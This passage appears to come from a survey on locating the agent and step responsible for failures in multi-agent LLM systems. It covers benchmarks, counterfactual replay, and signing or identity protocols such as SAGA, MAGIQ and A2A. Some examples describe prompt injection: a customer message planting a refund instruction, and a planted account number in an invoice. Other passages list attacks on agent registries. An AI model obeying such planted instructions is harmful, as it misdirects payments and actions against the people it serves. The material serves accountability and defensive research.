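In a long cascade, where one error sets off many others, the model may also fail to follow the log. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a separate detector that learns what normal runs look like, flags abnormal ones, and passes only the relevant evidence to whichever attribution method the engineer prefers. Across six such methods, this filtering improved agent accuracy by 11.2% and step accuracy by 7.7%.

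In ReCast, the method by Jin and colleagues, a language model reads the log but does not write a judgment. Instead, a small trained network ranks the steps using the language model's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes internally as it reads. After training on 1,044 successful and 1,496 failed runs from other sources, ReCast put the right step first in 45.4% of the CaptainAgent logs and 33.3% of the Magentic-One logs.

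### Errors planted on purpose

A collection of 184 logs is small, and labelling more by hand takes a long time. In 2026, Jiale Liu and colleagues avoided hand labelling in *Who&When Pro*. They replayed a successful run exactly up to a chosen point, injected one error there and let the agents carry on. Because the run had been going well until then, they knew where the error was. They built 12,326 failed runs this way, with text, images and video, using tasks from 26 existing benchmarks. Each run is labelled with the responsible agent, the decisive step and the type of error.

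2026 models do much better on these runs than on Who&When. On 300 text runs, Deng and colleagues found that reading the whole log at once gave a step accuracy of 68–72%, depending on the model, while DeFA reached 80.3%. On 100 runs with images or video, DeFA reached 80.0%. Recognising the type of error was harder. DeFA identified the right type in at most 41.0% of the text runs, and the whole-log method in at most 28.0%.

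Jin and colleagues tested on 1,251 text runs and got a wider spread of results. GPT-5.6 Luna found 33.3% of the errors when it read the whole log at once and 63.6% when it went through the log step by step. ReCast, which was trained on other runs from the same benchmark, found 91.4%.

There are good reasons to doubt that these scores would carry over to ordinary failures. The runs average only 7.5 steps, and a random guess finds about a quarter of the errors. Injection can also leave traces. Guo and colleagues found that Magentic-One's own progress record revealed the injected step in 636 of 811 runs, because that was the only step where the record differed from what the agent received. In runs from two other systems, each turn was labeled as injected or replayed. Guo and colleagues deleted these fields before testing.

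Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked for subtler traces of injected errors. They trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and gave it each step in isolation. It found the injected error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another system, smolagents. ALFAgent's written reasoning also stops right after the injected error, so picking the last step with any reasoning identifies the error 99.7% of the time.

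Models trained on these labels learned the shortcut. They scored 99.7–100% on the original ALFAgent runs, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error. Models without such training scored below 60% on the original runs and lost at most 9 points. Xu and Gao did not test ReCast, but it scored 91.4% after the same kind of training, and it scores far lower on natural failures.

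The AFTraj benchmark, whose test set has 108 injected and 55 natural failures, allows a more direct comparison. GPT-4.1 and a word classifier that was given only the current step both scored 50.3% overall. The classifier scored higher than GPT-4.1 on injected failures (65.7% against 48.1%) but much lower on natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%). The natural failures also came from different kinds of task, so injection may not explain the whole gap.

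### Longer and fuller records

Agents now often work for hundreds of steps, and accuracy drops sharply in long logs. Even DeFA found only 17.2% of the decisive steps in Who&When logs of 33 to 130 steps. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 natural failures from coding, travel planning, web browsing and similar work, averaging 156 steps. In half of them, at least 48 more steps followed the decisive error. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, reading the whole log gave a step accuracy of 7.6%. The paper's own method first retrieves suspicious passages in their original wording, then checks whether the error was already present in an earlier instruction. It identified the decisive step in 24.1% of cases and the responsible role in 51.1%, but always naming the role most often at fault in each type of task would have identified the role in 40.3%.

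A log can also record too little. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that existing benchmarks record what agents wrote but omit the inputs and context that developers use when debugging. In the payment example, such a log would show the researcher stating an account number but not the invoice it had read. If an outsider had planted the number in that invoice, the log would not show this, and the researcher would look careless. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, provides fuller records of 220 natural failures. ReCast's step accuracy on two parts of it was 35.7% and 27.0%.

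The best figures on each benchmark in late 2026 are as follows.

| Benchmark | Failures | Best step accuracy | Agent accuracy of that method | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | natural | 52.7% (Deng and colleagues) | 72.3% | 184 logs, no training on labelled failures |
| Who&When Pro | injected | 91.4% (Jin and colleagues) | – | 1,251 text runs, trained on the same benchmark |
| Who&When Pro | injected | 80.3% (Deng and colleagues) | 85.4% | 300 text runs, no training on labelled failures |
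| AFTraj | mostly injected | 84.1% (Jin and colleagues) | – | 163 failures, trained on the same benchmark |
| TraceElephant | natural | 35.7% and 27.0% (Jin and colleagues) | – | two parts, trained on other failures |
| LongRCA Bench | natural | 24.1% (Zhang, Feng and colleagues) | 51.1% | 1,140 logs, no training on labelled failures |

Methods can be compared safely only if the same researchers tested them on the same logs with the same model. For example, Jin and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash read whole Who&When logs and got a step accuracy of about 18%, while Zhang, Feng and colleagues got at least 30% with the same model, method and benchmark. Differences in prompts or step numbering could explain the gap. *CatchBench* (2026) also points out that some studies count an answer as correct only if both the agent and the step are right.

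The benchmarks define the step to be found slightly differently. TraceElephant labels the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. For the payment, that would be the second approval, after which the buyer was bound to pay. Under Who&When's definition, it is the step with the researcher's wrong number.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

All these scores are calculated on the assumption that the label is correct. Yeonjun In, Sungchul Kim and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* by giving 289 logs to three experienced AI engineers, who worked independently and spent about 346 hours in total. The engineers marked every step they thought had led to the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps marked by at least one engineer, only 16.2% were marked by all three,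 and 56.1% were marked by just one.

Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because engineers can compare the same run with different good runs. If one engineer thinks that an agent should have searched the web first, and another thinks that writing code first was fine, they will disagree about where the run went wrong. The formal definition doesn't resolve this, because it refers to the corrected step without specifying the correction. An agent can usually correct a step in several ways, and perhaps only some of them would have saved the run.

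The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks understated language models' ability by marking reasonable answers as wrong. They had each model read a log three times, ranked the steps by how often the model blamed them, and compared this ranking with the engineers' votes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On the Magentic-One logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, while a random ranking scored 0.13. Combining three models from two developers raised the score to as much as 0.50, which is still well short of a perfect match.

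The study may also overstate how much experts disagree about the main cause, because engineers who mark every harmful step can agree on the worst mistake but differ on how minor a mistake is worth marking. Annotators for LongRCA Bench only had to name the earliest decisive step, following written rules, yet pairs of them agreed on the exact step in only 40.3% of cases and on the responsible role in 66.1%. In 38.1% of cases, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements and dropped 60 of 1,200 logs. A method that matches the final label 24.1% of the time is still weak, but trained people reading the same logs also fell far short of full agreement.

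An engineer can work with this uncertainty by treating the result as a list of steps to check. On TraceElephant's CaptainAgent logs, ReCast ranked the labelled step first in 35.7% of cases but among the top five in 78.0%, and checking five steps is much less work than reading a whole log. However, a company that wants to pass a loss on to the supplier of one agent will need more than a list of five possible steps or a single reader's verdict.

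### Symptoms that look like causes

A failure may become visible long after the step that caused it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the final symptom, such as a wrong answer or an early stop, from the decisive step. In one travel-planning log in LongRCA Bench, an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as the price for two nights. Other agents used the figure, and a later check fixed a different error in the food budget but did not correct the hotel total. Someone skimming the log would notice the budget correction because the agents drew attention to it, but the step that ruined the plan looked like routine data entry.

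*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) measured such delays in 60 failed coding runs by restarting them from many points. The decisive step typically came about a quarter of the way through, and the runs typically remained recoverable for another 19 steps. In 24 of the 60, no explicit sign of failure appeared after the agent first edited the code. The agent usually submitted a patch that didn't work.

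A visible mistake may not have caused the failure either. On the injected Magentic-One errors in Who&When Pro, a step where BLADE found that an agent had misused its source was the decisive one 59.5% of the time. On the natural failures in Who&When, the figure was only 11.9%, compared with 5.2% for steps without such a finding. Natural logs evidently contain many mistakes that are later corrected or make no difference. If one of the three reviewers had justified its approval with a garbled argument, it would look responsible for the payment, even though the other two votes were enough to release the money.

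A reader can't settle such cases from one log, because the definition of a decisive step refers to a run that never happened. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) acknowledges that a language model judging a log only approximates the counterfactual test. The model has to imagine the corrected step and guess how every other agent would have responded, and two readers who agree on every line of the log can guess differently. Reading also assumes that nobody has falsified the log. An investigator should therefore treat the step a reader picks as a hypothesis, and *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for running the counterfactual.

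## Testing a suspected cause by rerunning the system

In counterfactual replay, an investigator restores the system to its state just before the suspected step, changes what one agent wrote or did there, and lets the agents continue. Agents built on language models vary from run to run, so the investigator repeats the continuation many times with the change and many times with the original step, then compares how often each version succeeds.

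After a suspected cause is corrected, the agents have to continue running live from that point. If someone corrects only the account number in the transcript, the later entries are still responses to the wrong number. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) points out that such an edited record can't show whether an agent would have passed on the fault or recovered from it. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns programming tasks but predicts the outcome of tasks it can't execute, which brings back some of the guesswork of inferring causes from a transcript.

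### The difference between two success rates

Let $Z=1$ if a run succeeds, let $a_t$ be the original action at step $t$, and let $a'_t$ be its replacement. The effect of the change is

$$\Delta_t = P(Z=1 \mid a'_t) - P(Z=1 \mid a_t).$$

The investigator reruns each version $k$ times and uses the observed success rates, $\hat p'$ and $\hat p$, as estimates of the two probabilities. The standard error of the difference is roughly

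$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p'(1-\hat p') + \hat p(1-\hat p)}{k}},$$

and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way.

Suppose the company in the payment example reruns its agents against a simulated bank. If fewer than two reviewers approve, the researcher looks up the account number again. The numbers below are invented and cover 20 reruns of each version.

| Change | Money arrives with the change | Money arrives without it | Difference | 95% interval |
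|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher gives the right number | 19 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.55 to 0.95 |
| Reviewer 1 refuses | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.10 | −0.15 to 0.35 |
| Reviewers 1 and 2 both refuse | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.62 to 0.98 |

The wrong number clearly mattered, even though the reviewers caught it in four of the unchanged reruns. With five reruns of each version, the margin of error would double from about 0.20 to 0.40. The result for reviewer 1 is compatible with no effect, and the company would need about 480 reruns of each version to reduce the margin of error for that result to 0.05.

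More reruns would reveal little about reviewer 1's vote, because replay has the same difficulty with overdetermined outcomes as the but-for test. The investigator has to think of changing two votes together.

### Runs that recover without a correction

A useless correction can seem to fix a failed run if the run isn't also repeated unchanged. Canale and Soulis (2026) measured this in *ReplayRCA*, using agents that handle refunds, product recalls and damage reports in a simulated online shop. A language model reads a failed run and proposes a replacement for one action. The test program then re-executes the recorded actions up to that step, checks that every observation matches the record byte for byte, and lets the original agent continue five times with the replacement and five times with its own action.

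In one run, the agent paid a customer the right refunds but sent an incomplete email at step 43. Replacing it with a better email led to success in all five reruns, compared with one out of five when the original email was sent again. Another model changed the refund at step 42 instead. None of the five reruns with that change succeeded, but three out of five did when the original refund was repeated, presumably because restarting one step earlier let the agent write a new email. For a fair comparison, the unchanged version therefore has to restart at the same step as the corrected one.

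Across all 62 failed runs, restarting at a random step without correction succeeded 27.7% of the time. The best of 13 models proposed corrections that raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the unchanged version.

How often agents recover by themselves varies a lot between systems. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) restored failed multi-agent runs at points where an agent had made a local error. For the MathChat team, working on the GSMPlus set of maths problems, continuing without change rescued 42.1% of failed runs and repairing the error rescued 49.4%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −3.0 to 17.7 points, so the repairs may have had no effect. For another team, answering general knowledge questions, the figures were 1.0% and 47.2%. An investigator therefore can't use the recovery rate without repair from one system as the control for another.

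A failure may also not recur when the system is rerun, even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most probable next token. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 536 failed multi-agent tasks from the start at this setting and got the same failure only 67.97% of the time. Plain reruns solved 6.90% of the tasks within three attempts, so most of the reruns that didn't reproduce the failure probably went wrong in some other way.

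Their replay system, SymTrace, keeps the steps before the change fixed. During the original run, it records every request to a model or tool and the response. To replay the run, it restarts the agents, checks each new request against the record and returns the recorded response without calling the model or tool. When the agents reach the chosen step, SymTrace makes the change and lets them call the real models and tools again. When no change was made, this method raised the reproduction rate to 80.78%, though all three replays reproduced the failure in only 52.43% of cases.

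### Drawing a step again: Causal Agent Replay

An investigator may not know what the right action would have been. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) removes the need to know by having the agent decide again and checking whether the outcome changes.

The method treats a run as a structural causal model of the kind Halpern uses, with randomness added. At step $k$, the agent receives a state $s_k$, which contains its instructions, its tools and all earlier messages. It draws an action $a_k$ from its policy $\pi(\cdot \mid s_k)$, the language model's probabilities for the possible actions. The environment returns an observation $o_k$, and at the end of the run a scoring function gives the outcome $y$. An investigator can intervene in five ways: draw $a_k$ again from the same policy, force a particular action, replace the observation, edit the history, or switch to a different model from step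 $k$ on.

For each step, the method's main test keeps everything earlier unchanged, draws a new action, runs the agents to the end $K$ times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the original result. In Shah's example, a support agent receives a customer message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund only carries out the decision made in the previous step, so drawing a new action at the refund step should change little.

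Redrawing step $k$ also means redrawing every later step. An irrelevant early step then appears to have an effect, because the step that mattered is redrawn too. Shah therefore places the cause at the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. He calls this the point of commitment, the last point at which a new decision could still rescue the run.

In the payment example, drawing the third vote again changes nothing, because two approvals have already released the money. Drawing the second vote again gives two reviewers another chance to refuse, so the rule may well pick the second approval, even though the researcher made the original mistake. If the reviewers approve in every rerun, the rule picks the researcher instead. The result therefore depends on how these particular agents tend to behave. It can also depend on the number of reruns, since a larger sample may reveal a small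 effect at a later step.

The method estimates Shapley values to divide responsibility among steps that interact. It defines $v(S)$ as the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in the set $S$ are kept as they were and the agents resample all the others. It adds steps to $S$ one at a time in random orders, follows each order with its reverse, and averages how much adding each step raises that probability.

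Shah tested this on an artificial model in which the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. When redrawn, each step goes wrong with probability 0.3. The probability of a bad outcome is $0.3^2=0.09$ if both steps are redrawn and 1 if both stay as they were, which leaves a total effect of 0.91 to divide between them. By symmetry, each step's share is 0.455. The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about 0 for a third, irrelevant step. Redrawing one step at a time would give effects of 0.91 for the first and 0.70 for the second, which add up to 1.61, far more than the total of 0.91.

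The other test also used an artificial three-step model, and the method found the step that decided the outcome. These two tests show that the calculations work when the answer is known, but Shah does not report how often the method finds the right step in a long run by real language-model agents.

### Editing a step: DoVer and REFLECT

DoVer and REFLECT start from a diagnosis and test it. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works mostly with Magentic-One, in which one agent, the orchestrator, makes plans and instructs the others. DoVer divides a failed run into attempts, each beginning with a new plan. For each attempt, a language model suggests what went wrong and rewrites either the plan or one of the orchestrator's instructions. The system then restores a saved state and runs three times from the edited message.

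Between 17.6% and 27.5% of these reruns succeeded on the Magentic-One tasks, as did 49.0% on GSMPlus with MathChat. Ma and colleagues counted a diagnosis as validated if at least two of its three reruns succeeded, and as refuted if the agents followed the edit but made little or no progress. On the Magentic-One tasks, they validated 15–35% of the diagnoses and refuted 14–24%. For example, one diagnosis blamed a web agent for not finding a file that it had already opened, and telling it to open the file changed nothing.

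Many of the other tests were inconclusive, often because an agent couldn't carry out the edited instruction. In one case, the orchestrator told the web agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen. After the researchers added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, three of the inconclusive cases became solvable.

DoVer's success rates don't show how much the edits contributed, because the study did not rerun the same steps unchanged. On GSMPlus, where Huang and colleagues rescued 42.1% of failed runs without changing anything, much of DoVer's 49.0% may have come from rerunning alone. The two studies used different models, so the figures can't simply be subtracted. On Magentic-One with similar tasks, unchanged replay rescued only 2.7%, which makes it more likely that DoVer's edits helped there. But the model that wrote the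 edits had the correct answer, so some edits may have contained hints.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to improve the diagnosis. A language model picks a suspected step and writes a correction specific to it. REFLECT adds this correction to the recorded conversation and lets the agent continue. If the outcome changes, the model compares the two runs to revise its diagnosis of where the error was. The study also includes placebo messages and corrections at the wrong step as controls. On four benchmarks, REFLECT located errors more accurately than every other method that used the same model as the judge, with the largest gains on runs with structured tool use.

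DoVer counts repaired runs, while REFLECT counts correctly located errors. A change can repair a run without undoing the original cause of the failure. Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each repair the same run. In the payment example, telling the buyer to phone the supplier before paying would also save the money, even though the buyer had made no mistake. A successful repair shows the company where it could add a check, but doesn't settle who was at fault.

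### Replay certificates

All of these tests assume that the restored system is in the same state as the original. Egor Pakhomov and Erik Nijkamp checked this assumption in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They used a simulated tool environment in which each tool call fails at random with a probability of 5% or 20%. They saved 24 states, restored five copies of each and used a hash function to confirm that the copies were identical. A fixed program that knew the right answers, used in place of a language model, then continued from each state and retried any call that failed.

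The five copies behaved the same as one another in all 24 states. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time.

The cause was the random number generator. A computer produces "random" numbers as a fixed sequence that depends on a starting value called a seed. By the time the researchers saved a state, the original run had already used part of its sequence, and the snapshot did not record how much. Each restored copy received the right seed but started the sequence from the beginning. All five copies therefore had the same tool failures at the same points, but these points differed from those in the original run. When the researchers also saved and restored the position in the sequence, all 24 states matched the original run. Replaying the recorded steps from the start also worked in all 24.

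In this experiment, the differences never changed the final result, because the program retried each failed call until it succeeded. A language model might change its plan after a failed call, but the experiment did not measure that. It did show that comparing restored copies with one another is not enough. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that every replay study report a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between the restored system and a separate reference run in which nobody changed anything. Researchers would set the required rate in advance. According to the paper, DoVer, REFLECT and Causal Agent Replay report no such measurement.

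The certificate must show either exact or statistical replay, depending on the claim. Exact replay means the restored run matches the original bit for bit when both receive the same random numbers. An investigator needs this to say what would have happened in that particular run, with tool failures and everything else held the same. Statistical replay requires only that the restored system produce each outcome about as often as the original would have from that point. This is enough for a claim such as "the right number raises the chance of success by 75 points", but the investigator needs many reruns of both versions and must decide beforehand how large a discrepancy to accept.

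Agreement between a replay and the original run also depends on what the researchers compare. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps such as email and music. With the declared settings, 42 replays matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before every interaction raised this to 68. Most of the gap came from differences in the printed expiry times of login tokens. When Liu and Lu compared only the databases and test results, 66 replays matched with the declared settings and 70 with the resets.

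Two replays can pass all of these checks and still differ in ways that affect later steps. In one case, an agent logged in 20 times. One replay produced 20 different login tokens, while the other reset its generator each time and so produced the same token every time. The printed output showed only the first token, so the two replays looked the same. Liu and Lu then logged out with the latest token and tried to change a playlist with the first one. This worked in the first replay but failed in the second, where logging out had cancelled the only token.

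### Obstacles outside the laboratory

Exact replay is often impossible with a model that another company hosts. Shah found that a model running locally replayed exactly when it had a fixed seed and handled one request at a time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp got identical responses in all 34 calls on a system they controlled, but in none of four repeated calls to a hosted model with the same request and seed. Four calls are a small sample, and the hosting service may have ignored the seed.

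Some actions can't be undone or safely repeated. Shah excludes real tools with side effects and uses simulated ones, and SymTrace's guarantees hold only if the researchers can reset or isolate everything outside the agents. In the payment example, the company can't send real money 40 times to test one step, so it needs a simulated bank that behaves like the real one and includes any fraud check that might have stopped the transfer.

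Long runs also take many reruns to test. The average log in Who&When has 22 steps, so resampling each step 20 times takes 440 partial reruns. A Shapley estimate with 100 random orders would take more than 40,000. Huang and colleagues found that replaying every run would take too many resources, so they sampled 100 runs for each system.

An edit can also create a history that would never have occurred. If the investigator corrects the account number in the conversation after the money has gone, the agents see the correct number alongside a bank record of a payment to a different account. The investigator can learn little about the original run from how they react to that mismatch. To measure the full effect of the error, the investigator has to restart the run from a point before the error, or change both the conversation and the bank record.

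Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues in which models corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claim seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory instead of their own reasoning. A correction that an investigator inserts as a user's message may therefore work partly because it seems to come from a user. Sampling the agent's action again avoids such artificial messages, but it can't test a correction that the agent would almost never make by itself.

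Finally, someone has to save enough information to restore the system before anything goes wrong. The published Who&When logs record only messages, which aren't enough to restore a system, so Ma and colleagues had to run the tasks again. Adding saved states to MathChat's software took one engineer a few days and about a thousand lines of code. That is manageable for a company that controls all its agents, but if an outside firm runs the researcher agent, the company can't restart that agent. It can only give the recorded message to its own reviewers and buyer, so the test depends on whether the outside firm actually sent that message.

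## What a signed message proves about its sender

Reading a transcript and rerunning a system both assume that the record correctly shows who said what. But the data firm may deny that its researcher sent the wrong account number, or a reviewer's log may show a refusal where the buyer's log shows an approval. The company has to settle such a dispute before it can work out what the message caused. A digital signature helps, but how much it helps depends on what the agent signed, who held the key and where the content came from.

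### The fields of a signed message

Suppose the researcher signs only the words "pay account 40-1182". Anyone who obtains that message can attach it to a different invoice, forward it to another customer or present it again next year. The signature remains valid each time, because nothing in the signed text conflicts with the new use. The researcher should therefore sign a fuller record,

$$m = (\text{sender},\ \text{receiver},\ \text{task},\ H(\text{content}),\ \text{time},\ N), \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m),$$

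where $H$ is a hash function, $sk$ is the researcher's private key and $N$ is a number that the researcher uses only once. Each part blocks a different false claim.

| Field | In the payment example | False claim it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | the data firm's researcher | "A different agent sent this." |
| Receiver | the company's buyer | "The researcher sent this to us" (from another customer) |
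| Task | invoice 4711 | "This number was for invoice 4712." |
| Content hash | digest of the account number and the text around it | "The message gave a different number." |
| Time | 3 March, 10:02 | "This is the current number" (a year later) |
| One-use number | 58213 | "The researcher sent this twice." |
| Signature | tag over all the fields above | "The company made this record up." |

The fields only help if the buyer checks them. It has to verify the signature, recompute the digest, compare the receiver and task with its own, and reject any message that is too old or repeats a one-use number. Because each message includes a time, the buyer can reject everything older than, say, ten minutes, and then it only has to remember the one-use numbers from the last ten minutes. But the signer fills in the time, so a dishonest sender can backdate a message undetected unless someone else recorded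 when it arrived.

A signature alone also doesn't prove the sender's name, since anybody can generate a key pair and sign as "the data firm's researcher". The buyer therefore needs a certificate, a signed document in which an authority it trusts states that a given public key belongs to a given name.

### Why an encrypted connection is not enough

Agents usually communicate over TLS, the protocol that also protects web pages. With mutual authentication, each agent presents a certificate and signs part of the opening exchange to prove that it holds the matching private key. The agents then agree on shared session keys and use them to encrypt and authenticate everything that follows.

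This gives the buyer good reason to believe that the researcher is at the other end. But any message the buyer saves is text it could have written itself. A complete recording of the encrypted traffic would not prove who sent the messages either, because the buyer had every key needed to fake everything after the opening signature. That signature shows at most that the researcher's key was used in some connection. Cryptographers call such authentication non-transferable, because the receiver can't use it to convince an arbitrator.

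The shared key of a message authentication code causes the same problem between a reviewer and the buyer as it did between the data firm and the company. Suppose the buyer's log contains an approval from reviewer 2 with a valid code, while reviewer 2's own log contains a refusal. Either the reviewer approved and somebody later changed its log, or the buyer invented the approval. If reviewers sign their approvals with private keys that the buyer doesn't have, the second explanation drops out. (Some messaging systems choose shared keys deliberately, so that people can deny what they wrote.)

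The signature protects the buyer better than it protects the reviewer. If reviewer 2 refused and the buyer ignored the refusal, reviewer 2 can show a signed refusal, but could have signed it afterwards. To prove that the buyer received the refusal, reviewer 2 needs a signed receipt from the buyer.

### SAGA

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built SAGA, a system that links every agent to a person and limits which other agents may contact it. Its central service, the Provider, keeps a register of users and agents. If the data firm and the company both used SAGA, the researcher would reach the buyer as follows.

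1. An employee of each firm registers as a user. An outside identity service confirms who the person is, and a certificate authority certifies the user's public key.
2. Each user generates keys for the agent and signs the public ones together with the agent's name, device and network address. The buyer's user also deposits a batch of one-time public keys and a contact policy, which lists who may contact the buyer and how many of these keys each contact may use.
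3. The researcher asks the Provider for access to the buyer. If the policy allows it, the Provider hands over a single one-time key.
4. The two agents connect over TLS and check each other's certificates. The researcher presents the one-time key and its registration, which the Provider has signed. Each agent then combines its own private key with the other's public key, and both arrive at the same secret.
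5. The buyer creates a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, encrypts it with that secret and sends it to the researcher. The researcher attaches the token to every request.

Syros and colleagues tested eight kinds of attacker. Seven failed: one with no certificate, one with no token, one with an expired token, one with somebody else's token, one that presented another agent's registration, one that the contact policy excluded, and one that tried to register copies of itself. The eighth had a valid token, so the buyer in our example would have dealt with it until the token expired. The researchers assumed that nobody could break TLS or corrupt the Provider.

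The researcher has to go back to the Provider only when its token runs out. For $m$ requests and a limit of $Q$ requests per token, the total overhead is about

$$(\text{round trip to the Provider} + t_{\text{crypto}})\cdot\lceil m/Q\rceil,$$

where $t_{\text{crypto}}$, the time for the cryptographic calculations, was 7 milliseconds. A hundred requests with a limit of ten therefore need ten visits. A higher limit saves time, but it also lets a compromised agent send more requests before anyone can cut it off. In a test where two agents on different continents scheduled a meeting, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to a task for which the language model needed about 50.

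SAGA gives an arbitrator good evidence of who owns the researcher, because the user signed the agent's keys, but much less evidence of what the researcher said. Under the protocol, agents don't sign individual requests, the buyer itself made the token, and both agents know the secret that encrypts it. The company therefore couldn't use the token to prove that the researcher sent a particular account number.

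Even the evidence of ownership depends on an honest Provider. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) shows that a compromised Provider can skip the identity check and admit users who correspond to no real person. These users' agents would produce valid signatures, but an investigator who traced them would find only an account that belongs to nobody.

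The safest remedy that Laws and colleagues tested is to run many copies of the Provider and require a quorum of honest copies for every operation, but this cut throughput on the most common requests to about 1% of SAGA's. Monitoring the Provider's logs preserved about 95% of the throughput, and sending it test requests preserved about 85%. These two methods detect a dishonest Provider but don't stop its first false registration. The team therefore also proposes a hybrid that reserves the quorum for the agents with the most privileges.

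### MAGIQ

*MAGIQ* (Avizeh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), the successor to SAGA, aims to attribute individual messages as well. In the paper's example, a malicious agent asks an innocent one to write part of an attack program, and the innocent agent's owner should later be able to prove where the request came from.

MAGIQ also uses cryptography that should withstand quantum computers. A NIST draft recommends phasing out the common public-key methods by 2030 and retiring them by 2035. If somebody could one day calculate the researcher's private key from its public key, they could forge a message and backdate it to today. A signature alone would then no longer show who had signed a message, whether old or new.

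Registration works much as in SAGA, with a Provider that follows the rules and users who own the agents. When the researcher wants to contact the buyer, the Provider checks both agents' policies and signs a statement naming both. The researcher sends the buyer this statement and a signed opening message, which contains the researcher's identity, its limits and a random value $r_1$. The buyer answers with its own limits and a random value $r_2$, and both agents compute the session key $k = H(r_1, r_2)$. Every later message carries an authentication code under $k$ and a token that counts messages.

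The tokens come from a hash chain, an idea Avizeh and colleagues take from systems for very small payments. Suppose the user allows the researcher three messages. The researcher starts with a value $s_0$ and hashes it three times to get $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. The user signs $s_3$. The researcher reveals $s_2$ with its first message, and the buyer checks that $s_2$ hashes to $s_3$. The researcher reveals $s_1$ with the second message and $s_0$ with the third, and then has no tokens left. The buyer can't work out the next token, because reversing a hash function is infeasible.

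MAGIQ also mixes the position in the chain, the session and the receiver into each step:

$$s_j = H(s_{j-1},\ j,\ \text{session},\ \text{receiver}).$$

This prevents the researcher from spending the same tokens with another agent or in another session, and lets the buyer see exactly where a sender tried to cheat.

Avizeh and colleagues state that anyone can verify which agent sent a message and which user owns that agent, but the protocol they describe doesn't seem to achieve this. The researcher signs only the opening message, which contains no request. In later messages, the token does not depend on the content, and both agents hold the key for the authentication code. The buyer can therefore combine a token it has received with any account number and compute a valid code. At most, an arbitrator could use the tokens to count the researcher's messages. The owner of the innocent agent in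 the attack-program example would have the same problem.

MAGIQ's formal security proof uses a narrower notion of accountability, in which a corrupted agent is identified if it sends an invalid message or exceeds its budget and the session breaks off. Proving to an outsider what a valid message contained is a separate task, which the agents could do by signing each request or by both signing a digest of the whole session when it ends. This would probably add little time, since the researcher's entire part in the opening exchange, including a signature, took about 4 milliseconds.

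Avizeh and colleagues measured both systems with agents in Europe and Asia, a Provider in the western United States, and at most ten requests per session.

| | SAGA | MAGIQ |
|---|---|---|
| User registration, on the user's side (once) | 2.3 milliseconds | 36.2 seconds |
| Cryptography per request, on the sender's side | 1.44 milliseconds | 0.03 milliseconds |
| Data to set up a session | 2.12 KB | 88.65 KB |
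| Data per request | 0.59 KB | 0.56 KB |
| Total overhead for a task with two agents | 0.165 seconds | 0.176 seconds |

MAGIQ's registration is slow because the user's computer has to prepare a large tree of signing keys, and its sessions need more data because quantum-resistant signatures are bigger. With three agents, the overhead rose to 0.336 seconds. In the two-agent tests, the newer language models took 7 to 30 seconds to do the work itself, so speed is hardly a reason to leave agents' messages unprotected.

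### What the Agent2Agent protocol signs

SAGA and MAGIQ are research designs, while Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that Google announced in 2025. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents from different vendors can use it to find one another and work together without seeing each other's internals.

Version 1.0 of A2A supports signatures on agent cards, the files in which each agent publishes its skills, its network address and the credentials it requires. The signer first puts the card into a standard form, with a fixed order of entries and fixed spacing, so that the client later hashes exactly the same characters. The client then fetches the signer's public key and checks the signature. In the procedure the Agentic AI Foundation describes, the signature comes with the address of the key. An impostor could therefore sign a false card and supply the address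 of its own key, so the client has to know beforehand which addresses to trust.

A2A leaves that decision to the deployer. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from the software company API7, explains that cards may carry signatures and that clients should verify any they find. It adds that whoever runs the client must choose which signers and algorithms to accept, where to get the keys and what to do when somebody revokes one. In AG2, a framework for building agents, signing a card and checking it are optional and independent of each other (AG2's *Card Signing*), so a developer can easily end up with signed cards that no client checks.

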